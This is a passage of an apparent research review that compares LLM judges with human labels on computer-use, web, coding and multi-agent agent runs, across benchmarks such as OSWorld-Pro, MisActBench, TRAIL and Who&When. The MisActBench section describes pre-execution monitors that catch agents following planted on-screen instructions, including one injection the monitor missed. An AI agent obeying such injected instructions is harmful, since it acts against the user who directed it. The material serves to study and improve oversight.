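Switching on reasoning changed QwQ-32B's alignment by at most 0.3 points across 24 comparisons, whereas it added 6.1 points to Qwen3-8B's step accuracy on *AgentProcessBench*. The models differ, but the tasks may also help explain the gap. A plan of two to five calls contains no tool output to misread and no earlier mistake to trace, so a judge has much less to reason about than in a finished run.

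## Judges against human labels on web and computer-use trajectories

A judge of a computer-use agent has to work mostly from screenshots. The agent sends commands such as "click at (125, 61)", and a judge can't tell from the coordinates alone whether that click saved a file or closed a window. About 62% of the actions in *OSWorld-Pro* click or move the pointer, so Wang and colleagues draw each action on its screenshot as a semi-transparent mark, for both human annotators and judges.

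A judge can misread the position of a click even when it has the screenshot. In one *MisActBench* run, the user wanted a summary slide in a presentation program, and the agent clicked at (339, 76). The judge mistook that point for the "Window" menu and concluded that the click had nothing to do with slides. Ning and colleagues found that most misunderstandings of actions occurred because the judge matched coordinates to the wrong part of the screen.

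The runs are also long. *OSWorld-Pro* runs average 55 steps, and the longest has 149. Each step includes a full-size screenshot. The set with the longest tool-use runs in the last section averaged 14 steps per run, all text.

### The OSWorld-Pro experiment

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 305 tasks containing 2,814 subgoals. Each step has a label for each of four questions (target, feasibility, progress and completion), so the 67,264 labels cover about 16,800 steps. The main score is the unweighted average of a judge's macro-F1 scores on these questions.

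The judges were the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, from most to least expensive. Each ran at six levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the average macro-F1 and, in brackets, the estimated cost of judging all 305 runs.

| Reasoning effort | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% ($189) | 77.2% ($95) | 71.0% ($10) |
| Low | 78.4% ($193) | 75.6% ($98) | 70.6% ($10) |
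| Medium | 80.1% ($199) | 76.2% ($99) | 71.3% ($10) |
| High | 81.5% ($206) | 77.1% ($103) | 72.9% ($11) |
| Extra high | 82.0% ($220) | 79.3% ($115) | 74.5% ($13) |
| Maximum | 82.0% ($250) | 80.9% ($155) | 75.7% ($15) |

A human reviewer, labelling blind, scored 95.4%.

The baseline for these scores is well above zero. Going by the published label frequencies, a judge that named every subgoal correctly but always answered "feasible", "progress" and "not completed" would score between 41% and 46% on those three questions, and about 58% on average with subgoals included. Sol at maximum effort scores nearly two-thirds of the way from that average to the human reviewer's. It falls short of the reviewer almost entirely on feasibility and progress.

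The gap to the human reviewer is probably larger than 13 points, because the chained scoring counts an answer only if the judge got the previous question right. When a judge errs on an early question about a step, its later answers about that step are excluded, so its average leaves out many of the steps it handled badly. The reviewer rarely erred, so the reviewer's average covers nearly all the steps, including the hard ones. Comparisons between judges have the same problem, since each judge's average covers a different set of steps.

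### The effects of model size, reasoning and cost

At maximum effort, moving from Luna to Terra adds 5.2 points and multiplies the cost by ten. Moving from Terra to Sol adds another 1.1 points and multiplies the cost by 1.6. In early experiments, the average score varied by up to 0.6 points between repeated runs of the same judge, and Wang and colleagues then ran each judge only once. Terra is clearly better than Luna, but Sol's advantage over Terra is small enough that a different sample of tasks might change it.

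More reasoning usually helped, but not at every level. Terra did better with no reasoning than with low, medium or high effort, though its lead over high effort was only 0.1 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small reasoning budget may cut a model's thinking short, which would not affect a model that answers directly. Luna's score also dips at low effort, but by too little to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs, and Sol's does not dip. The explanation is plausible for Terra, but a dip in one model out of three is not much evidence for a general rule.

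Sol's score rose 7.2 points between no reasoning and maximum effort. About 6.6 of those points came from better recognition of completed subgoals, while its score on feasibility fell. The extra reasoning is therefore much more useful for identifying which milestones an agent reached than for judging whether it was attempting something impossible.

Reasoning adds fairly little to the cost here because reading the run makes up most of it. An average run takes about 145,000 input tokens, or about 2,600 per step. The published totals imply that input accounts for about 93% of Sol's cost without reasoning and 71% at maximum effort, so going from no reasoning to maximum effort raises its cost by only a third. Terra at maximum effort slightly outscores Sol at medium effort for 22% less money, and Luna at maximum effort matches Terra at low effort for about a sixth of the price.

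Judging a run cost about 82 cents with Sol and 5 cents with Luna, both at maximum effort. These prices assume the lowest price band for input length, so the longest runs could cost more. The human labels took more than 16 hours of work per task.

### Three ways to show a run to a judge

Wang and colleagues tried three main designs for the judge, with dozens of smaller variations in between.

1. In the first design, the judge received one step and one subgoal at a time. Each request contained the screenshot, the agent's reasoning and its action, and asked whether the step targeted that subgoal. If the answer was yes, further requests asked about feasibility, progress and completion. An average run has 55 steps and 9.2 subgoals, so it needs about 500 requests to find the targets and around 165 more for the other questions. All the requests about targets can run at the same time, but each one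 sends a screenshot again, so the judge reads every screenshot about 12 times.
2. The second design gave the judge a memory. Each request listed all the subgoals and the ones that the judge had assigned to earlier steps. It also stated the rule that an agent can only stay on its current subgoal or move to the next. The number of requests now grows with the number of steps alone, but they have to run in order, because each depends on the previous answers. If one request took ten seconds, an average run would take about nine minutes and the longest about 25.
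3. In the third design, a single request contains the whole run, with the reasoning, action and screenshot for every step, followed by the list of subgoals. The judge returns all four labels for all the steps at once.

The first design ignored the order of the subgoals. If an agent opens a "File" menu at step 3, the judge might reasonably interpret this as the start of saving the document, even though saving is the ninth subgoal. The memory solved this. But Wang and colleagues noticed that the judge was mostly reusing information from its earlier requests, which made it natural to combine everything into one request.

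The third design probably has another advantage. Each screenshot appears to show the screen just before the action, so the result of a click is visible only in the next step's screenshot. A judge that sees one screenshot at a time has to guess whether the click worked, but one that sees the whole run can check. It can also see how the run ends, as the annotators could.

Wang and colleagues publish no scores for the first two designs, so their results don't show whether the single-request design improved agreement with people. That design was faster and used fewer requests, and there are good reasons to expect better labels from it.

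### Only one model family could be tested

A single request can contain hundreds of megabytes of screenshots. Claude, Gemini and the open-weight models returned errors about request size, number of images or input length, and only the GPT-5.6 models accepted it. This seriously limits the result because the three judges come from the same developer and probably share much of their training, so they may share weaknesses. A Gemini model was the best judge on *AgentProcessBench*, but how it would do on *OSWorld-Pro* is unknown. The 82% is the best score from one model family with one design, and another family might do considerably better or worse.

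Wang and colleagues nevertheless use Sol at maximum effort to rank 14 agents, including Sol itself. They were initially concerned that it might favour its own runs, but it placed four Claude models above itself. This is reassuring, but Sol could have added a few points to its own score and still come fifth. Human labels on a sample of its runs would show whether it did.

Some of the ranked agents also produced runs longer than any that people had labelled. The longest labelled run had 149 steps, while MiniMax M3 averaged 201 steps per task. The judge may work equally well on these longer runs, but the comparison with human labels doesn't cover them.

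### Detecting off-task actions before they run

Ning and colleagues tested judges that must assess an action before it happens, so that a bad one can be stopped, whereas the *OSWorld-Pro* judges review a finished run. The judge sees the user's request, the history, the current screen and the proposed action, and predicts whether people labelled the action as misaligned. The 2,264 labelled actions in *MisActBench* come from 558 trajectories.

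They compared three methods:

- Task Shield breaks the user's task and the agent's action into small instructions and compares them in pairs.
- InferAct works out which task the agent seems to be doing and compares it with the one the user requested.
- DeAction, their own method, first makes a quick check that approves obviously appropriate actions. It sends the rest to a longer analysis, which looks for planted instructions on the screen, interprets the action, predicts its outcome and then decides whether it serves the user.

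The first two methods come from earlier work, and Ning and colleagues adapted them to screenshots. The table gives the F1 score on misaligned actions for each method with four underlying models.

| Underlying model | Task Shield F1 | InferAct F1 | DeAction F1 | DeAction precision | DeAction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.4% | 61.6% | 70.7% | 80.1% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.6% | 64.3% | 80.4% | 88.2% | 74.0% |
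| GPT-5.1 Instant | 65.1% | 64.7% | 79.4% | 73.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 66.9% | 62.3% | 82.8% | 89.9% | 76.8% |

Flagging every action would give an F1 of 61.3%, and the two older methods do hardly better. The figures for InferAct with Claude Sonnet 4.5 imply that it flagged 88% of all actions. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of model, since DeAction with the weakest model beat both older methods with the strongest model.

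DeAction with GPT-5.1 Thinking agreed with the human labels on 85.9% of actions. Its Cohen's kappa, calculated from its precision and recall, is about 0.71. The annotators agreed with each other at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, but they could see the screen after the action, which may explain some of the difference.

DeAction keeps most of its advantage without the long analysis. On a random subset of the actions, the quick check alone had an F1 of 77.8% and took 4 seconds per action, compared with 79.9% and 11 seconds for the full method. The analysis mainly reduces false alarms, raising precision from 70.6% to 85.4% but lowering recall from 86.7% to 75.1%.

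DeAction caught 90% of the actions in which an agent followed a malicious instruction, 74% of harmful mistakes and 68% of harmless but irrelevant actions. These figures imply an overall recall of 81%, which matches none of the four models in the table, so they probably come from a different run. Actions that follow malicious instructions are easier to catch because the instruction is usually visible on the screen, but the judge can still miss them when the instruction is well disguised. In one run, a document contained an instruction to open ten terminal windows to download a dataset, and the judge accepted this as part of the instructions for the task.

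There is no strong sign that the detours Ning and colleagues inserted into some runs made the benchmark too easy. For the harmful mistakes and irrelevant actions, they found a recall of 72.5% in runs with inserted detours and 66.5% in the others. With so few actions, a gap of six points could easily be chance.

False alarms are a bigger problem for everyday use. With GPT-5.1 Instant, DeAction wrongly flagged about a quarter of the aligned actions in *MisActBench*. On *OSWorld* tasks with no attacks, the same combination flagged 16% of all agent steps. People didn't label those steps, but misaligned actions are rare in such runs, so most of the flags were probably mistaken. They had little effect on task success because DeAction asks the agent to reconsider instead of stopping it. Across three agents, success rates changed by between −2 and +5 percentage points.

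### Benchmarks with common and rare errors

Two further benchmarks have human labels on single steps of computer-use runs, and the best judges' results look very different on them. In *CUARewardBench*, the Youtu-Agent Team (2025) labelled only the actions that mattered most to a run's success. Let $S$ be the event that the run succeeds, $o_i$ the screen before action $a_i$ and $o_{i+1}$ the screen after it. The action is correct if it makes success more likely and wrong if it makes success less likely:

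$$\text{correct: } p(S \mid o_{i+1}, a_i) > p(S \mid o_i) \qquad \text{wrong: } p(S \mid o_{i+1}, a_i) < p(S \mid o_i)$$

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a real run, so annotators estimate them by judgement. The team mostly left out redundant actions, which don't change the probability, because they do less harm and are hard to identify reliably. The team preferred good actions that were not obvious and bad actions that looked reasonable. The result is 346 labelled actions, 182 good and 164 bad, from runs of fewer than 25 steps.

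The team tested seven vision-language models, which read both images and text, with three different prompts. An ensemble that requires a unanimous vote did best. People agreed with 81.7% of its "good" verdicts and 85.1% of its "bad" verdicts. Always answering "good" would be right 52.6% of the time. These are strong results, but if a split vote leaves an action without a verdict, as the voting rule suggests, the two agreement figures cover only the easier actions. In a review of 53 of the judges' mistakes, 36% were reasoning errors and 30% were failures to understand the image.

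Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, instead labelled every step. Their benchmark, CUAStepBench, has 5,634 steps from 278 tasks in 177 applications, and people labelled only about 500 of those steps as wrong. The table gives the scores for finding the wrong steps.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.0-Flash | 48.7% | 43.0% | 45.7% |
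| SeekJudge-9B, a small trained model | 44.5% | 33.1% | 38.0% |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 49.5% | 30.6% | 37.9% |
| CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7% | 12.6% | 21.2% |
| Flagging every step | about 9% | 100% | about 16% |

Even the best judge missed more than half of the errors, and more than half of its alarms were false.

Much of the gap between this result and the F1 of 82.8% on *MisActBench* comes from how common errors are. They make up 44% of the actions in *MisActBench* and about 9% of the steps in CUAStepBench. If DeAction with GPT-5.1 Thinking caught the same share of bad steps and raised false alarms at the same rate, its F1 would fall from 82.8% to about 62% in a set with 9% errors, which is more than half of the gap.

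The choice of tasks probably explains much of the rest. Wan and colleagues ran their own judge on a larger pool and kept the runs in which it was confident of neither success nor failure. This is a sensible way to tell good judges apart, but it means the 45.7% score applies to difficult runs rather than typical ones. There is also no score for a second human on the same steps, so we can't tell how many of the apparent mistakes come from disputable labels. They did test a human expert on whether whole runs succeeded or failed, and the expert's F1 was 82.2%.

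### Screenshots or text descriptions

A judge can read the screenshots directly, or another model can first turn them into text. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on web tasks in English and Korean. Its judge decides whether the agent's final answer completes the task, whether the agent saw the evidence it needed, and whether that evidence supports the answer. These are verdicts on whole trajectories, so the results don't directly measure agreement on individual steps.

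In Nam and colleagues' method, a model first lists what is visible in the screenshots, including prices, labels, icons and pictures. It then matches these items to the claims in the agent's answer and to a list of required checks written by people. Finally, it decides whether the matched items support the claims and satisfy the checks. Nam and colleagues compared this method with three ways of giving the images directly to the same judge. The table shows agreement with human verdicts on the same runs, grouped by run length.

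| Input to the judge | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted evidence as text | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, reduced | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Eight screenshots at a time, with text from earlier screens | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

Extracted text did better in all nine comparisons, by 17 to 39 points. The groups are probably small. The main check against human verdicts used 126 runs, so each group has about 42 if this comparison used the same runs. That makes the exact size of the advantage uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a result this consistent.

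A model also had to read the images to produce the text, so this doesn't show that judges are bad at reading images. The difference is that the model recorded what was on the screens before making its judgement. Shrinking the screenshots may also have made small print unreadable in one of the alternatives.

Wan and colleagues found a related effect. They always gave the judge the one screenshot that decided the verdict, and the verdicts got worse as they added more screenshots from the same run. Adding the same amount of meaningless image data did no harm, so the length of the input was not the cause. The verdicts seem to get worse because screens from the same run look similar.

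Their own system avoids this by never showing a model more than two screenshots at once. One component describes what changed between the screens before and after each action. Another identifies the button or field at the coordinates of a click, so the main judge doesn't have to interpret bare coordinates. The main judge reads the resulting text and can ask up to eight rounds of questions about single screenshots. With Qwen3-VL-8B and the same instructions for rating steps, this system had an F1 of 27.3% on the wrong steps in CUAStepBench, compared with 21.2% and 15.5% for two other systems, one of which puts many screenshots into a single request. All three scores are low, but the comparison suggests that text descriptions also help in judging single steps.

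Ning and colleagues gave DeAction the history of the run in three forms. A list of past actions worked worst, adding the screenshots helped, and replacing the screenshots with a short description of each step worked best. The descriptions averaged 41 tokens each, compared with more than 1,000 for a screenshot, and reduced the time per action from 18 seconds to 11. Writing them doesn't require a strong model. When GPT-5 mini wrote the descriptions and made the quick check, DeAction's F1 stayed at about 80% and its cost fell by 65%. When GPT-5 mini did the final analysis instead, F1 fell to 71%.

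A judge given a text description can't recover anything the description leaves out. In one *EVIDENT* run, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the extracted list omitted the relevant details, so the judge couldn't verify the claim. The judge disagreed with people most often on tasks that depended on such visual details.

Given these results, part of the *OSWorld-Pro* judges' shortfall against the human reviewer may come from receiving up to 149 screenshots in a single request, and not from an inability to understand the steps. However, the GPT-5.6 models may handle many images better than the models in the other studies did, and they also receive the agent's reasoning and a written account of each action. Wang and colleagues could test this by giving the same judges a short description of each screen change instead of the screenshots. The requests would then be small enough for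 Claude, Gemini and the open-weight models as well.

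## Judges against human labels on coding and multi-agent traces

A coding agent's run is almost entirely text, so a judge doesn't have to work out what a click did, but the run's length makes it hard to judge. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) includes runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs from GitHub projects. The raw records of these runs averaged more than 600,000 tokens each.

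People who label coding runs usually mark the errors or describe the agent's behaviour instead of rating every step, probably because single steps are hard to rate. An agent may open four files before it finds the one with the bug, and an annotator can't easily decide which of those four were reasonable places to look. The project's own tests also show whether the final code works, so developers mainly want to know where a failed run went wrong.

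A list of errors is hard to convert into step ratings because an unmarked step may be good, neutral, or a mistake the annotator missed. In *TRAIL*'s coding runs, annotators marked errors in 19% of steps. If every other step counts as acceptable, a judge that never flags anything has a step accuracy of 81%. Researchers therefore often report recall, but a judge can raise its recall by flagging more steps.

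### TRAIL: errors and their locations

*TRAIL* contains 148 traces. About four-fifths are attempts at GAIA research questions, and 31 are coding runs. Each trace is a structured log of spans, where a span is one recorded operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging read the spans in order. For each error, they recorded the span, the category (one of 20), the evidence, a description and the impact (low, medium or high). They found 841 errors in 575 of the 1,987 spans.

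Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the errors. In one coding trace, the agent tried to print the first 20 entries of a file tree but printed the first 20 characters instead, which the annotators marked as a low-impact formatting error. *AgentProcessBench* does not penalize some formatting lapses. Deshpande and colleagues also gave the coding agent extra restrictions, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors, so the mix of errors is partly a result of the set-up.

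The annotators did not check facts against sources outside the trace. If an agent reports a wrong date and nothing in the trace contradicts it, the reference labels do not include that error.

Deshpande and colleagues don't report a kappa, but they describe agreement as high because reviewers of 63 traces changed 5.6% of the spans in coding runs and 5.3% in GAIA runs. The reviewers were correcting existing labels, and two people labelling independently would probably differ more. The percentages are also low partly because most spans contain no error. The review covered 30 coding traces, and 30 traces from this collection would contain about 186 erroneous spans, so the 25 or so changes amount to about one for every seven erroneous spans.

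Each judge gets three scores. Category F1 measures whether it reports the right kinds of error, location accuracy measures whether it names the right spans, and joint accuracy measures whether it gives the right category at the right span. The table shows the scores of five judges from spring 2025, which are now mainly of historical interest.

| Judge | GAIA: category F1 | GAIA: location | GAIA: joint | Coding: category F1 | Coding: location | Coding: joint |
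|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 54.6% | 18.3% | 14.8% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.7% | 37.2% | 10.0% | 21.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| o3 | 29.6% | 53.5% | 9.2% | too long | too long | too long |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.4% | 20.4% | 4.7% | too long | too long | too long |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.8% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 16.6% | 0% | 0% |

The joint scores are low partly because the task has 20 categories, some of which overlap. When an agent repeats a useless search, one person might call it a waste of resources and another might call it poor information retrieval. There is no score for a second human on the same task, so nobody knows how much of the gap between 54.6% and 18.3% comes from such disagreements.

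Location accuracy fell as traces got longer, with a correlation of −0.38. More reasoning helped o3 find the right spans. Its location accuracy on GAIA rose from 33% at low effort to 54% at high effort, but its joint accuracy was slightly better at medium effort than at high.

### Six specialised judges on the same traces

Later work reports much higher figures on *TRAIL*. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, replaced the single judge with six, each responsible for one aspect of the run:

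- Logical consistency: do the steps follow from what the agent already knows and from its instructions?
- Execution efficiency: does the agent avoid redundant work?
- Plan quality: is the plan a good way to reach the goal?
- Plan adherence: does the agent follow its plan?
- Tool selection: does it choose the right tools?
- Tool calling: does it call them with valid inputs and read the results correctly?

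The judges were instances of Claude Sonnet 4 with different prompts. Jia and colleagues removed repeated messages so that the traces would fit in the model's context window. They used half of the 117 GAIA traces to develop the prompts and tested the prompts on the other 59, which contain 281 marked errors. Three annotators then read the judges' output and decided whether it covered each error and cited the right span.

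Together the six judges found 95% of the errors and located 86%. *TRAIL*'s original judge found 54% and located 31%. Giving it a description of the agent system raised the share it located to 49% but hardly changed the share it found. Jia and colleagues conclude that dividing the work among specialised judges caused the improvement. This is plausible, but an error counts as found if any of the six judges reports it, so some of the gain comes from having six chances to catch each error instead of one. Running the original judge six times and pooling the results would show how much.

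The bigger problem is that these results leave out false alarms. Jia and colleagues publish a precision for each judge, between 37% and 88% for finding errors in the test set, but they seem to have calculated it only on the 281 marked errors. The tool-calling judge, for example, found 124 of the 128 errors in its own area, and its precision of 88% implies 17 false positives. Its published accuracy of 92.5% matches these numbers only if the calculation covers just the marked errors, and the same is true of the other five judges. A "false positive" is then a real error that the judge found although it belonged to another judge's area. Warnings about faultless spans aren't counted, so a developer can't tell from the precision how many false alarms to expect.

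Jia and colleagues noticed that their judges sometimes flagged real errors that the *TRAIL* annotators had missed. The reference labels are therefore incomplete, so people would need to check every flag to count false alarms fairly.

Measured agreement also depends heavily on how strictly someone matches a judge's output to the human labels. When a language model did the matching instead of people, the share of errors the tool-calling judge was credited with finding fell from 96.9% to 78.6%, with the same prompts and test set.

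This matters for the coding traces, where Jia and colleagues used only the model to check. They tested three of the judges on these traces because the coding agent wrote no explicit plan and relied mostly on a single tool. After a program automatically improved the prompts, the judges found 83% of logical consistency errors and 85% of tool-calling errors in a test set of 16 traces with 126 errors. These are the best results on *TRAIL*'s coding runs so far, but they measure whether judges noticed an error, not whether they located it.

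### Which of these statistics can be compared

Jia and colleagues also compared the scores judges and people gave to whole GAIA traces. The table shows Cohen's kappa between judge and human for each dimension, next to the share of errors each judge located in the test set.

| Dimension | Kappa, development set | Kappa, test set | Errors located, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | 0.64 | 0.52 | 72% |
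| Execution efficiency | 0.73 | 0.76 | 83% |
| Plan adherence | 0.82 | 0.77 | 86% |
| Plan quality | 0.71 | 0.50 | 57% |
| Tool selection | 0.86 | 0.86 | 64% |
| Tool calling | 0.66 | 0.67 | 41% |

The kappas measure agreement on one overall score per trace, while the last column measures how often the judge located individual errors. The tool-selection judge agreed with people best on the overall score but located fewer than two-thirds of the tool-selection errors. The test set gives a fairer comparison because the prompts contained examples from the development set.

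In the first version of the paper, Jia and colleagues called the 86% "agreement", but it is recall, because it covers only steps that people had already marked as wrong. It can be compared with the original judge's 31% and 49%, which come from the same errors and the same kind of check, but not with the kappas or with the 81.6% step accuracy of the best judge on *AgentProcessBench*, which also counts correct steps.

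Agreement between people was 0.70 on the development set and 0.67 on the test set. Jia and colleagues call this a consensus agreement rate and don't define it further. The judges' kappas, which are corrected for chance, average 0.74 and 0.68 on the same sets. If the human figure is also corrected for chance, judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but if it is a raw share of matching scores, judges did better. The human figure covers whole traces, and there is no figure for how well two people agree on the location of an error.

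Even the kappas are hard to interpret. On execution efficiency in the test set, the judge and the human gave the same score on a three-point scale in only 36% of traces, yet the published kappa is 0.76. Ordinary kappa can never be higher than raw agreement, since rearranging its formula gives

$$p_o = \kappa + (1 - \kappa)\,p_e \geq \kappa$$

for any kappa up to 1. The two figures must therefore come from different labels or a different version of kappa. One possibility is that they come from different annotators. The main text describes one person scoring each trace and a second verifying the scores, while the appendix describes three people grading the traces.

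### Naming the one decisive step

Some studies ask people to name only the step that caused a run to fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* for 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In these systems, several agents share a task: one may browse the web while another reads files and a third assigns the work. The dataset, Who&When, therefore records both the agent responsible and the step.

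The formal definition is a thought experiment. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step $t$. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction turns failure into success:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

This works well if a run contains one serious mistake. But suppose an agent has to add up the cost of a flight and a hotel, and it misreads the flight price at step 3 and the hotel price at step 8. Correcting only one of these mistakes would still leave the total wrong, so neither step is decisive.

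Zhang and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the steps after the correction become correct as well. Correcting step 3 then makes the run succeed, and step 3 counts as the decisive error because it comes first. But if the agent had made a harmless slip at step 2, correcting it and everything after it would also lead to success, so the slip would count as the decisive error. Taken literally, the definition selects the first mistake of any kind. In practice, the annotators had to judge for themselves which mistakes mattered.

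The written guidelines also differ from the formula. Annotators first chose the agent that made the most serious mistake, then one of that agent's steps. If one agent got the flight price wrong by $10 at step 3 and another got the hotel price wrong by $500 at step 8, annotators following the guidelines would choose step 8, while the formula selects step 3. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, annotators still had to choose an agent.

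Three experts each labelled about a third of the runs and marked the labels they were unsure of, which were 15% to 30% of the total depending on the expert. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, and each then checked another's work. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, partly because they had to visit the websites the agents had used. They voted only on one another's uncertain labels, so there is no agreement figure for the whole set. The closest substitute is the kappa of 0.67 that Qi and colleagues' annotators reached on the responsible step in coding runs, but that figure excludes the most disputed runs.

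### Judge accuracy in 2025

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with three methods. In the first, the judge read the whole run at once. In the second, it read the run one step at a time and stopped at the first error it identified. In the third, a binary search, it repeatedly chose which half of the remaining steps contained the error. The table shows the results when the judge was not given the task's correct answer.

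| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

On the short runs, which have at most 10 steps, none of the three methods did better than guessing the step at random. There are only 58 long runs, with up to 130 steps each, so 8.8% means five correct answers and 3.5% means two, a difference too small to rank the methods reliably. The study's best-known figure, a step accuracy of 14.2%, averages results from the short and long runs, with and without the correct answer provided. Random guessing would score 11.6% averaged the same way.

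When the judge read the whole run, it was much better at naming the agent than the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a judge can blame the right agent for the wrong action because an agent acts many times in a run. All three methods also identified the agent that caused the most failures across the set of long runs. A developer could therefore use a judge to learn which agent to improve, even if the judge is usually wrong about individual steps.

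Agreement is much higher when near misses count. For the long runs, the judge that read everything at once matched the human label exactly only 4% of the time, but came within five steps of it 43% of the time. However, a window of five steps either way covers 11 steps, which is most of a 17-step run.

### Accuracy since then

In Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, people labelled the critical failure step and a category of failure in 170 failed runs. The runs come from 11 settings, including the management of technical incidents and open-ended work with files and web pages. Their automatic method has three stages:

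1. It derives constraints that the run should satisfy. For the refund agent described at the start, one constraint might be that a check of eligibility comes before any refund.
2. It tests the constraints at each step and records every violation with its evidence.
3. A judge reads this record and chooses the critical step and the category.

On average, the method was 75% better at locating the step than earlier methods. If this is a relative improvement, it would raise an accuracy of 20% to only 35%.

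*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) used Who&When to test models that rate single steps, taking the lowest-rated step as the decisive error. The existing reward models did poorly, and so did AgenTracer, a model trained to find decisive errors. This approach would have trouble even with perfect ratings, because the worst-looking step in a run is often a consequence of the decisive error.

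*StepFinder* (2026) describes a small trained model that does significantly better on Who&When than methods that prompt a language model. The model uses the position of each step and gives more weight to early steps, so some of its advantage may come from learning where the labels tend to fall rather than from analyzing the runs better.

A step's position can help predict whether humans label it as the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares judges with three rules that ignore the content of a run and always choose the first, middle or last step. On one set of retail tasks, always choosing the last step is right 96% of the time. The set was designed so that many failures are omissions. If an agent never cancels an order it should have cancelled, no single action is wrong, and the human label falls on the step where the agent gives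 up.

A judge without that convention may reasonably choose an earlier step, where the agent should have acted. Telling the judge about the convention raised its accuracy to 85% on one set of tasks and 31% on another, still below the rule that always chooses the last step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* attributes most of the judge's errors to a different definition of "decisive". The last-step rule scores high only on tasks with many omissions. In other groups' benchmarks, the labelled step falls early or in the middle of the run.

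A judge can find every error in a run and still name the wrong step as the decisive one. The GAIA traces in *TRAIL* contain about five marked errors each. If all five could have caused the failure, a judge that found them all and picked one at random would match the label 20% of the time. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* notes that decisive-step labels are often ambiguous, because choosing the step can take considerable expertise. A low score on a decisive-step benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge would rate single steps badly. A high score is better evidence that it would rate them well, since a judge that reliably names the decisive step must be able to recognise at least some bad steps.

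### Labels for behaviour

A label can also describe an agent's action without evaluating it. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed a scheme with 10 broad actions, such as planning and executing, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. A language model applies these labels to passages in an agent's thoughts and actions.

To test the scheme, two of the researchers independently labelled 20 sentences they had not used to develop it. The researchers then compared the language model's labels with those of the main human coder.

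| Level of label | Two people: kappa | Model and main coder: kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 10 broad actions | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 46 sub-actions | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The model seems to do worse than a second person on the broad actions, but the sample is tiny. If chance agreement is 23%, the kappas of 0.87 for the two people and 0.74 for the model and the main coder correspond to 18 and 16 matching labels out of 20, so the whole difference may be two sentences. The 95% Wilson intervals for raw agreement would then be about 70% to 97% for the two people and 58% to 92% for the model and the main coder. The sentences come from research papers that describe agents, so they are probably tidier than the raw text of a coding run.

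For raw runs, Gao and colleagues checked whether three models ranked the broad actions by frequency in the same order. They conclude that the labels are good enough to compare agents by their broad actions, but that finer labels and failure diagnoses need more validation.

In one of their examples, SWE-agent failed to fix a bug in Django, a web framework. It noted that it ought to test its change, observed that it couldn't run a Django server, and submitted the change anyway. The model labelled these passages as planning a check, recognising a limit and ending the run. Together the labels describe a likely mistake, though none of them is a criticism. A judge that rates steps would also have to decide whether the agent could have tested the change another way.

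Gao and colleagues looked for this pattern in 32 SWE-agent runs and found it in four of the 16 failed runs and one of the 16 successful ones. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. They had firmer evidence that failed runs contain more reflection near the end. Reflection made up 9.5% of the labels in the last three turns of failed runs and 2.8% in successful ones, a difference of 6.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.2). But the model assigned all these labels, and the interval doesn't account for its labeling errors.

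### Direct evidence on step ratings for coding agents

Few studies compare judges with human labels on coding and multi-agent traces. No published study seems to have scored judges against people's independent ratings of every step in ordinary software-repair runs as good, neutral or bad. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* comes closest because it uses those three labels, but its agents write code to solve tasks involving several kinds of media instead of repairing software. The human labels in *Failure as a Process* started from a model's draft, so they are not fully independent.

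*TRAIL*'s coding runs are the best substitute because the annotators read every span, although they recorded only errors. The 31 runs contain 1,010 spans, or about 33 each. With the intracluster correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, the design effect is about 4.2, so the spans provide about as much information as 240 independent ones. All the runs come from one agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and current agents may make different mistakes.

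A larger set would not take especially long to label. *TRAIL*'s annotators needed about 40 minutes to mark the errors in a coding run. Even if rating every step took twice as long, two people could independently label 300 runs in about 800 hours combined, less than a sixth of the time that went into *OSWorld-Pro*.

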